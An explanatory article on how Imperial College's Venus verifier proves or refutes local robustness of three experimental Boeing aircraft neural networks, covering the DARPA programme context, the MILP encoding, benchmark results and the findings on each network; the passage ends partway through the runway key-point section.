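# Formal verification of Boeing's aircraft neural networks by Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues

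## The collaboration between Imperial College and Boeing

In 2021, four computer scientists at Imperial College London and three researchers at Boeing published a mathematical analysis of two neural networks that Boeing had built for experimental aircraft systems. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. The first network labels obstacles in camera images as vehicles or people, and anything else as novel. The second estimates the probability that an aircraft landing at an airport without a control tower will collide with another vehicle.

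In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used formal verification to check whether small changes to an input could alter either network's decision. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a defined set. Their program, Venus, came from Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial and expresses the question as a set of linear constraints. Venus either proves that no change within a stated limit alters the decision or produces a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

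The image network withstood very small changes, but Venus found counterexamples for half of the sampled images at the largest changes tested. The collision network kept its decision in nearly all of the sampled cases. Two years later, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al., 2023) covered a third Boeing network, which helps an aircraft work out its position and orientation during landing.

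### Testing, proof and local robustness

Engineers usually judge a network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. The score estimates how often the network errs on similar inputs, but it doesn't show whether the network will be right on a particular untested input, even one that looks identical to a test image to a person.

Tiny changes to an image can matter because their effects add up. Boeing's image network takes in 255 × 255 pixels in three colours, or 195,075 numbers. In a simplified example, a single unit multiplies each of these numbers by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising each number that has a positive weight by 0.001, and lowering each of the others by the same amount, changes the sum by 195,075 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 19.5. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.04. Real image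 networks are more complicated, since each unit processes only a small patch and effects build up over several layers, but they too can pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail on a change chosen to cause an error. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations.

Local robustness is the property that rules them out near one chosen input. If x₀ is that input and f(x) is the network's decision on an input x, the network is locally robust at x₀ when

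for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀).

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, and the perturbation radius ε limits that change. All the values may change at once, each by up to ε, and the decision has to stay the same for every combination.

If each pixel in a grey, 100-by-100-pixel picture of a lemon can stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, there are 3 to the power of 10,000 possible pictures, a number with 4,772 digits. A supermarket scale that recognises fruit from photographs is locally robust at the original picture if it identifies every one of them as a lemon. Testing could never cover them all, though it might disprove robustness by finding one that the scale identifies as a potato. A proof of robustness has to cover the whole set at once.

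Because the robustness is local, a proof for one photograph of the lemon does not extend to a photograph of the same lemon from another angle. Robustness also does not make a decision correct, since a scale that labels every picture "potato" is perfectly robust. For this reason, Kouvaros and colleagues started from images that Boeing's network had already classified correctly.

### The people and their parts

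Lomuscio came to neural networks from logic. By his own account, he took a PhD in 1999 on formal epistemic logic, which describes what agents know, and spent the 2000s on model checking for multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact. Model checking automatically determines whether a system's possible behaviours meet a formal requirement. He then worked on swarms and, from about 2015, on machine learning models. He is now Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial and leads a group called SAIL, formerly VAS. The group's *Assured Autonomy* project page lists two lines of research, one on neural networks in isolation and one on learned components as they interact with each other and their environment. The Boeing papers belong to the first and are about what a network computes from a given input, not what the aircraft does afterwards.

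In 2021 Lomuscio also launched a company, Safe Intelligence, to sell verification software. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, an article for Imperial's news service, that the company raised £4.15 million in seed funding, with Lomuscio as chief technology officer. Silverman illustrates the product with the example of a landing. A conventional test tries an AI autopilot in the light of one sunset, whereas the company's platform checks the full range of lighting changes a sunset could create. Lomuscio and his colleague Panagiotis Kouvaros both list Safe Intelligence beside Imperial on the 2023 paper, so by then they had a commercial as well as an academic interest in the method.

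The other Imperial authors in 2021 were Francesco Leofante and Yang Zheng. The Boeing authors were Trent Kyono, Dragos Margineantu and Denis Osipychev of Boeing Research & Technology, the company's research arm. Boeing assembled the image collection, trained both networks, wrote the simulator that generated the collision data and built the software that calls off a landing when the predicted risk is too high. Imperial provided the verifier. Imperial College London's *Venus*, an entry in an online catalogue of tools, lists Kouvaros, Elena Botoeva and Lomuscio as its contributors. The paper lists its seven authors alphabetically, so it is hard to tell what each person contributed. Margineantu also worked on the 2023 study, with two other Boeing researchers, Blake Edwards and Calvin Chung.

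### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

Boeing built the two networks for Assured Autonomy, a programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 under DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA also paid for part of Imperial's work. When DARPA (2017) announced the programme, it argued that existing safety standards suit systems with a human in the loop and assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. One alternative is to run an autonomous vehicle until its accident rate is known and compare that with the human rate. DARPA considered it prohibitive to rely on this method alone, since it could take millions of physical trials over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but, in the agency's view, gives very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences. The programme's manager, Neema (2017), stated in *Assured Autonomy* that traditional testing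 would require 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. He took these figures from a report on self-driving cars by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

DARPA's stated goal was "continual assurance". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) defines this as assurance that engineers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor and update while the system operates. A proof about a finished network can contribute only to the design-time part.

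Neema's plan separated the teams that developed assurance tools from the teams that supplied systems to test them on. A platform team would write unclassified challenge problems, provide models and simulators, and explain the engineering to the other teams. It could not also win a contract to develop the tools. Boeing was the platform team for aircraft, and Northrop Grumman was the one for underwater vehicles. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that several companies would develop algorithms for testing on Boeing's equipment, including a modified Cessna. This arrangement explains why an aircraft manufacturer let university researchers look for faults in its networks. It also means that the networks were research prototypes built as test problems, so the results are not findings about Boeing's commercial aircraft.

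### The taxiing network

The programme's first phase lasted 18 months, and Boeing's part of it dealt with aircraft on the ground. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the closing demonstration, for which Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT. The teams used a flight simulator and a small test aircraft. During the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When someone degraded or blocked the camera feed, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. Collins Aerospace contributed a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system during operation and switches to a safe response when something seems wrong. The company showed the monitor intervening after engineers simulated a defect in the learned component.

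Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that, unlike Venus, searches for failures by simulation. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many simulations began with the aircraft up to 8 metres away, the researchers gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

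Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were. They used VerifAI to vary the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day over more than 4,000 runs. With TaxiNet, the aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and where a second runway crossed the first and hid the markings. Its results were also erratic on clear afternoons. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those hours, and the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, every failure they retested disappeared, which indicated that the network had caused those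 failures.

Retraining on new images from varied conditions raised the share of successful runs to 82%. A version whose training images over-represented the crossing and the start of the runway reached 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs, though it did worse than the other retrained versions over the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment.

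DARPA credited the teams' tools with "provably enhancing system safety". That is generous to VerifAI, which starts from a formal requirement but draws each result from one simulated run, so the outcomes of runs that nobody simulated remain unknown. Even 4,000 random runs without a failure would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 1,300. Venus can rule out every failure in the set of inputs it examines, but that set is a tiny neighbourhood of one input, and the result applies only to the network. Fremont and colleagues argue for their own approach on the grounds that shadows and runway crossings could easily occur in real operation, unlike pixel-level adversarial examples, and that their simulations detect failures of the whole aircraft.

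### The Caravan flight

Boeing later used a learned system in flight. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe software that steers an aircraft around another one and back to its route. They trained its network in a simplified two-dimensional simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. The system avoided the other aircraft and regained its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the two aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. The simulations also made the task easier, because the other aircraft never changed its intentions and the system knew both aircraft's exact positions and speeds.

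A live demonstration followed in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, with a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. The 98% figure comes from the simulations, not this flight. Osipychev and colleagues say that the failure rate is too high for the system to work alone and that it needs a safety layer on top. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace presents such a layer in his slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). In his design, a monitor predicts where the aircraft would go under the network's plan and under a conventional backup plan, then selects one of the two.

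The network flown on the Caravan and the collision network that Kouvaros and colleagues verified are different. Boeing built both, both take eight numbers as input, and both simulators imitate a Caravan. The verified network has two intermediate layers of 128 units and outputs a single probability of collision, which the landing software uses to decide whether to go around for another approach. The flown network has two layers of 256 units and outputs manoeuvres. A proof about one network does not apply to the other. Cofer reports a separate analysis of a Boeing avoidance network with Marabou, a different verifier. The analysts confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found a case in which it fails to turn away from oncoming traffic at the minimum distance.

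### How Imperial came to the work

It is unclear exactly when Imperial started working on Boeing's networks. SAIL (2018) announced its Assured Autonomy grant on 1 March of that year without mentioning Boeing. Under Neema's plan, tool-makers would learn about the platforms and then try their methods on the platform teams' problems, so the programme probably brought Imperial and Boeing together. DARPA's account of January 2020 lists Berkeley, Collins and SGT as Boeing's partners, but not Imperial. Imperial may have joined Boeing's work in the second phase, or it may already have been involved but had no part in the taxiing demonstration. The joint paper was in preparation by the spring of 2021, since it cites a web page accessed on 23 March, and it was published that November.

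## How Venus proves or refutes robustness

Venus takes a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and determines whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For local robustness, X contains every input within the perturbation radius of the chosen input, and Y contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, split this check into one problem per rival class. A network that recognises the ten digits therefore gives nine problems per image.

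Venus searches for a counterexample, here an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It writes the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. If Gurobi finds values that meet all the constraints, they include a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property is true.

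### The encoding

Each unit in the network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. This step is linear, so it can go directly into the MILP. The unit then applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. ReLU's slope changes at zero, so no single linear equation describes it.

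Venus gets around the bend with a method called the big-M encoding, which Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, set out in the paper that introduced the tool. Suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. For the output h = ReLU(z), Venus adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

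- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h has to be 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l. If δ is 1, the fourth becomes h ≤ z, so h has to equal z. The third has no effect because h never exceeds u. The four constraints therefore allow exactly the values that ReLU produces.

Many units don't need a δ. If l is at least 0, the unit is always active and Venus sets h = z. If u is at most 0, Venus sets h = 0. Such units are called stable. Only the unstable units, where z can be positive or negative, make the problem hard.

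### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₂ − h₁.

The property to prove is y > 0.3. Since x is always positive, the second unit is stable and h₂ = x. The value 2x − 1 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the first unit is unstable and needs a δ. Venus adds the negated property, y ≤ 0.3, and the MILP is:

- 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6
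- h₁ ≥ 0
- h₁ ≥ 2x − 1
- h₁ ≤ 0.2δ
- h₁ ≤ 2x − 1 + 0.2(1 − δ)
- x − h₁ ≤ 0.3

With δ = 0, h₁ is 0 and the last line requires x ≤ 0.3. With δ = 1, h₁ is 2x − 1, so y is 1 − x and the last line requires x ≥ 0.7. No x in the allowed range meets either condition, so the MILP has no solution and y > 0.3 for every allowed input. The lowest value y reaches is 0.4, at both ends of the range.

If the engineer asks for y > 0.45 instead, the last line becomes x − h₁ ≤ 0.45. Then x = 0.4 with δ = 0 meets every constraint, so it is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on 0.4. A proof can't be checked as quickly, so anyone relying on one has to trust the verifier.

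### Bound propagation

Venus needs l and u to write the constraints. It computes them by bound propagation, which carries the limits on the input forward through the layers. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. In the example, h₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and h₁ between 0 and 0.2, so y is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which neither proves nor refutes y > 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines h₂ at x = 0.4 with h₁ at x = 0.6, and no single input produces both values. In a deep network, such errors grow from layer to layer.

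Symbolic bound propagation reduces the problem by keeping bounds as formulas in x instead of numbers. Between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, h₁ is at most x − 0.4, the straight line from 0 to 0.2. Hence y is at least x − (x − 0.4) = 0.4, which proves the property without splitting it into cases.

When straight-line bounds are too loose to settle whether the network is robust, Gurobi uses branch-and-bound. It first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this looser problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise Gurobi picks a δ, creates one subproblem with it set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each. Tighter bounds help because they make more units stable and bring the looser problem closer to the original.

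### Input splitting

Venus can also split the input set. Cutting the range of x at 0.5 makes the first unit always inactive in one half and always active in the other, so neither half needs a δ. If a network has several inputs, Venus tries halving the range of each and chooses the split that leaves the largest share of units stable on average. It keeps splitting while the gain in stability seems worth the extra subproblems, then solves the subproblems in parallel and stops at the first counterexample.

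Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, a standard test set of 45 small collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, because each network has only five inputs. It does little for images, because halving the range of every pixel once in a 28-by-28-pixel picture would create 2^784 subproblems.

### Dependency analysis

For inputs with many dimensions, Venus relies on dependencies between units. If the example had a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x − 0.45), that unit would be unstable on its own, since x − 0.45 runs from −0.05 to 0.15. But the first unit is active only when x is above 0.5, and the third is then active too. Two unstable units normally have four on/off patterns, but "h₁ active, h₃ inactive" cannot occur, which leaves three. Venus records this as the constraint δ₁ ≤ δ₃. Each dependency of this kind removes a quarter of all the patterns in the network, although different dependencies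 may remove some of the same patterns.

Suppose the output is 2h₃ − h₁. It never falls below 0, but the straight-line limits allow −0.05 at x = 0.45, so they are too loose to prove that it stays above −0.01. Splitting on h₁ proves it. If h₁ is inactive, the output is 2h₃, which cannot be negative. If h₁ is active, h₃ is also active and the output is exactly 0.1. Venus avoids a split on h₃ in both cases.

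To find a dependency between two units in the same layer, Venus computes the sign of each unit's z where the other's is zero. At x = 0.5, where 2x − 1 is zero, x − 0.45 is positive, and at x = 0.45, where x − 0.45 is zero, 2x − 1 is negative. These signs establish the dependency. To find dependencies between adjacent layers, Venus uses the fact that an inactive unit contributes nothing to the next layer, which can narrow the bounds of a unit there enough to make it stable. Botoeva and colleagues proved that dependencies between more distant layers follow from those between adjacent ones, so Venus doesn't have to look for them.

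More dependencies appear as Gurobi fixes more units, so Venus repeats the analysis during the search. But the analysis takes time, and on images of handwritten digits, Botoeva and colleagues got the best results by running it at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

They compared Venus with three other verifiers on 100 of these images, using a network with two layers of 512 units. Venus solved all 100 in 5,953 seconds. NSVerify, an earlier MILP-based tool from Lomuscio's group, solved 95 and took 4.5 times as long. Neurify, which combines symbolic bounds with splitting, solved 65 and ran out of memory on the other 35. Its total time was 21 times that of Venus, but this ratio is misleading because the researchers counted each failure as a full hour. On the images that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all solved, Neurify took 7 seconds and Venus took 573.

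Dependency analysis also accounts for only part of the gain over plain MILP. Adding it alone to the big-M encoding cut the average time on the shared images from 38 to 26 seconds but left two of the 100 unsolved. Adding tighter ReLU constraints that other researchers published in 2019 barely changed the average but allowed all 100 to be solved. The team switched dependency analysis off for ACAS Xu, where Venus solved 170 of 172 problems.

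In this first version, Gurobi chose which unit to split on. Kouvaros and Lomuscio moved the choice into Venus. Their version builds a graph in which each unit appears once as active and once as inactive, with an arrow wherever one state forces another. It splits on the unit that would fix the most others, directly or through a chain of arrows, and discards a case if the arrows make some unit both active and inactive. After a set number of splits, it hands the remaining subproblems to Gurobi. Venus tries Gurobi alone first, so easy problems never reach this stage.

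With 30 minutes per problem, the new version of Venus solved all 336 problems in a test on ACAS Xu and digit networks. The next-best tool, nnenum, solved 293 and took 237 seconds on average, compared with 97 for Venus. The difference was greatest on a six-layer digit network at a perturbation radius of 0.05, where Venus solved all 25 problems. No competitor solved more than eight of these, and the old Venus solved three. When Venus picked units at random, it solved 18. Nnenum remained faster on ACAS Xu. Kouvaros and Lomuscio chose the splitting settings for each network separately, which may have helped Venus.

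### Why a complete verifier runs out of time

Venus is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, and complete, meaning that it always reaches a correct yes or no if it has enough time. Both guarantees assume exact arithmetic and may fail when a computer rounds numbers. Venus can take a very long time because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

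The reason is that a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to make every statement in a list true, where each has a form such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". If true is 1 and false is 0, then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when that statement fails and 0 when it holds. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, but the network from the worked example can exclude these. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

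Adding up one such term for each statement and each variable gives a network whose output is zero exactly when the input solves the puzzle. The output is therefore always above zero only if the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known method does that. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes 100 networks made from puzzles with known answers, which the annual competition includes to help expose faulty verifiers.

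A network with n unstable units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Twenty units give about a million, and 300, the number in one ACAS Xu network, give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound usually rules out large groups of patterns at once, but it isn't guaranteed to. If Venus runs out of time, it returns neither a proof nor a counterexample, as happened with some of Boeing's images.

Botoeva and colleagues varied the perturbation radius on the digit images from 0.01 to 0.2, and the problems were hardest for Venus between 0.05 and 0.07. At smaller radii, the bounds are tight, so robustness is easy to prove. At larger radii, there are many counterexamples to find. In between, the bounds are loose and counterexamples are still rare.

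Incomplete methods skip the search and stop once they have an overestimate of the possible outputs. They are usually faster and work on larger networks, and when a sound one reports a proof, the property holds. But when it fails to prove a property, the property may be either true or false. In the worked example, the interval bound of 0.2 failed to prove a property that was true.

### Changes for Boeing's networks

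Boeing's image network has roughly 100,000 units, and the existing version of Venus ran out of memory or time before it had written the MILP. In 2021, Kouvaros and colleagues solved this by extending Venus to use the sparse connections of convolutional layers when it writes the constraints. Each unit in these layers processes a small patch of the image. In this network's first layer, a unit depends on 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, or 75 numbers out of 195,075. Convolutional units also share their weights, so the network has only about 10,000 weights, going by the layer sizes in the paper, which shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

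Venus needed a more thorough rebuild to handle the 2023 network. That network is a U-Net, a type of network that labels every pixel of an image, and it has 75 layers, about 2 million weights and about 1.6 million nonlinear elements. Some of its connections skip over several layers, but Venus had been designed for layers in a single chain. Kouvaros and colleagues rewrote the bound propagation and the MILP encoding to work for any arrangement of layers.

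They also changed the order of the calculations. Venus now starts with loose bounds that are quick to compute and uses them to identify units that are certainly stable, which saves work when it applies the more precise method. In the worked example, plain intervals are enough to show that the second unit is always active, so only the first needs closer analysis. This version also tries to settle each case with symbolic bounds as it splits, and sends only the remaining cases to Gurobi.

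### The scale of verification in 2026

Venus was not entered in VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, so the results from those years show the field's progress but can't tell us how Venus would perform today. The competition still has links to Lomuscio's group. Elena Botoeva, now at the University of Kent, co-wrote Bright, which came seventh in 2026, and Safe Intelligence helped pay for that year's computing.

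A tool called α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The leading tools run bound propagation on graphics processors and combine it with branch-and-bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a MILP, as Venus does.

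These are the best results on five of the 2026 problem sets:

| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Image recognition, fully connected layers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
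| Image recognition, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Generating road images and estimating distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |

Leading tools can thus settle most questions about image networks with a few million weights, the size of Boeing's U-Net. The CIFAR-100 result is better than it looks because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that problem set, left out images that simple bound propagation could verify. The last row shows that the tools can handle much larger networks when only a few inputs vary. The biggest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, but its 18 problems vary in difficulty because they range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image.

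Proofs remain much harder to obtain than counterexamples. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. Running without a graphics processor, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

The best tools can fail even on networks trained to make their robustness provable. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image networks, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. That network classified 85% of the unaltered images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove its decision both correct and robust for only 60%.

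## What Venus found in three Boeing networks

### The obstacle classifier

Boeing's obstacle classifier has to handle kinds of object that its training data did not include. The company's image collection shows ground vehicles, people and airplanes, in sequences that follow an aircraft's approach. Boeing trained the network only on the vehicles and people, and kept the airplanes as an open category that the network should report as novel.

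The first layer applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, and the second applies 32 filters of 3 × 3. The next layer averages each filter's output over the whole image, and the averages pass through 128 units to two outputs. A final step called softmax turns these into confidences, y₁ for "vehicle" and y₂ for "person", which add up to 1. If y₁ is at least a threshold t₁, the network reports a vehicle. If y₂ is at least t₂, it reports a person. Otherwise, it reports a novel object.

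The network therefore has no separate output for novelty. If both thresholds were 0.8, for example, it would report a novel object whenever y₁ was between 0.2 and 0.8, so "novel" means "undecided between vehicle and person". y₁ also cannot move from the vehicle range to the person range without crossing the novel range, so if a small change to a vehicle image can alter its label, a change of the same size or smaller can alter it to "novel".

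Boeing chose the thresholds to balance a false alarm rate of 20%, where a false alarm means reporting a known object as novel, against an overall error rate of 30%. Kouvaros and colleagues then picked 20 images at random from those that the network had classified correctly. Venus had 7,200 seconds for each image at each perturbation radius:

| Perturbation radius (ε) | Robust | Not robust | Timed out | Average time per proof | Average time per counterexample |
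|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 s | – |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 2,720 s | 4,850 s |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 | – | 4,200 s |

Because of the timeouts, the number of robust images could be anywhere from 6 to 18 at a radius of 0.001 and from 0 to 10 at 0.01. The researchers write that a longer time limit would let Venus certify the remaining images, but it might find counterexamples instead.

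One of the counterexamples at 0.01 was an altered picture of a vehicle, which the network classified as a novel object. The network still detected an obstacle, so the consequences would depend on how the aircraft responds to novel objects. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest adding such images to the training set to make the network more robust.

### The size of the image changes

How large a change these radii allow depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper does not state. Cameras commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and engineers often divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, which makes one step about 0.0039. On that scale, a radius of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a step, 0.001 is about a quarter of a step and 0.01 is about two and a half steps. If the network takes values from 0 to 255 directly, a radius of 0.01 is a hundredth of a step.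 These conversions are not in the paper.

Venus certified all 20 images at only one radius, 0.0001. On either scale, the original is the only 8-bit image within that radius. The proofs still cover some other inputs, because resizing a photograph can produce values between two 8-bit steps, but the changes they cover are much smaller than ordinary camera noise.

Verifiers can handle larger changes when the images are smaller. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used Marabou to check a prototype Airbus network that labels runway objects. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the smallest noise radius in the study was 0.05, or about 13 steps. Of 1,097 images, 235 were robust at that radius, 325 were not, and the rest were undecided. At 0.1, 14 were robust.

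The Airbus network takes greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers compared with Boeing's 195,075, and has about 8,000 ReLU units. Small changes add up less across fewer inputs, and fewer units make the search shorter. The comparison suggests that shrinking the input is one way to make useful proofs possible, though it doesn't show that Airbus trained its network better.

### The collision predictor

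The collision predictor has only eight inputs: the aircraft's two position coordinates, heading and speed, and the same four numbers for another vehicle. Boeing generated its training data by simulating traffic in a flat 10-by-10-kilometre area, where other vehicles sometimes broke the traffic rules. It labelled each example by whether the run ended in a collision. During a landing, the software runs the network once for each vehicle on the ground and triggers a go-around if the predicted collision probability is above 0.75 for any of them.

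The output unit uses a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to turn a number z into a probability. Venus does not support this function, so Kouvaros and colleagues converted the threshold instead. Because σ(z) always rises as z rises,

σ(z) ≥ 0.75 exactly when z ≥ ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Venus then only has to check whether z stays on the same side of 1.10. The conversion involves no approximation.

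The researchers took 50 situations in which the network had correctly predicted a collision and 50 in which no collision occurred. Venus settled each case in less than a second. All 50 no-collision cases were robust up to ε = 1.5, the largest radius in the study. Of the collision cases, 48 were robust at every radius from 0.05 to 0.5, 47 at 1 and 45 at 1.5. A counterexample at one radius also counts at every larger one, so the same two cases must have failed from 0.05 upwards. The network's output for those two was probably only just above the threshold.

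The threshold may explain some of the difference between safe and collision cases, because z can change more in a safe case before crossing it. If the network gives a safe case a 1% chance of collision, z is −4.6, which is 5.7 below the threshold. If it gives a collision case a 99% chance, z is 4.6, which is only 3.5 above the threshold.

### When the right answer changes

Kouvaros and colleagues offer a different explanation. As the radius grows, the set may begin to include situations in which the aircraft should not go around, because there would no longer be a collision.

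Suppose an aircraft is 1,000 metres from a crossing and travelling at 50 metres per second, while a truck is 200 metres from it and travelling at 10 metres per second. Both arrive after 20 seconds and collide. If the truck travels at 9 metres per second instead, it arrives 2.2 seconds later, when the aircraft is already 111 metres past the crossing. The network ought to predict a lower probability of collision, but the robustness check counts any drop below 0.75 as a failure.

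The check assumes that the right answer is the same throughout the set. That is reasonable for invisible changes to a photograph, but not for changes to a vehicle's speed or position. Even a perfect predictor would fail the check for a collision case close enough to a safe one. It is more dangerous when the set around a safe case includes some real collisions, because a network proved robust there misses them.

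Running the simulator from each counterexample would help show which ones are real errors, but the paper reports no such test. Checking the proofs this way would be harder because it would require a mathematical description of all the situations in the set that lead to a collision.

The researchers also changed one input at a time by up to 1, which is closer to the failure of a single sensor. Out of 50 collision cases, changes to the other vehicle's speed produced three failures, and changes to each of the other seven inputs produced one. The researchers explain that a slower vehicle may no longer be in the way. The truck example fits this explanation. Slowing the truck by 1 metre per second makes a difference of 111 metres, compared with 20 metres for the same change in the aircraft's speed and 5 metres for moving the truck back by 1 metre. However, the difference between three failures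 and one is small in a sample of 50.

These comparisons depend on the units of the inputs, which the paper does not give. In a related Boeing simulator, Osipychev and colleagues measured positions in metres, headings in degrees and speeds in metres per second, then rescaled every input to run from −1 to 1. The results rule out that scale for the radii in the collision study. On that scale, each input would differ by at most 2 between a safe case and a collision case, so the point halfway between them would be within 1 of both. At a radius of 1.5, the two sets would overlap in a region around that point. The probability there would have to be at most 0.75 for one proof and at least 0.75 for the other, so it would be exactly 0.75 throughout the region. This would have to hold for every one of the 50 × 45 pairs of robust cases, which is not credible.

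The radii are therefore probably in physical units, although this argument is not in the paper and is not enough to determine which units. If they are metres, degrees and metres per second, ε = 1.5 allows a vehicle's position to change by up to 1.5 metres along each axis of a 10-kilometre square, so a clearly safe case would be expected to stay safe. If headings are in radians, however, 1.5 is about 86 degrees, and the same result is much more impressive.

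### The runway key-point network

The third network finds 16 key points in a picture of the runway taken from an approaching aircraft: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. Boeing's software first reduces a photograph of 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to a grey image of 112 × 112. The network, a 75-layer U-Net, then produces a heatmap for each key point, which scores every pixel by how likely it is to be that point. The software chooses the pixel with the highest score.

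The purpose is to calculate the aircraft's pose, which consists of its position and orientation. Boeing knows the real-world coordinates of the 16 points, so a method called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) can look for the pose that best explains where they appear in the picture. If pₖ is a point's real position, vₖ is its detected position in the image and π is the camera's projection, PnP typically chooses the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

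Σₖ ‖π(Rpₖ + t) − vₖ‖².

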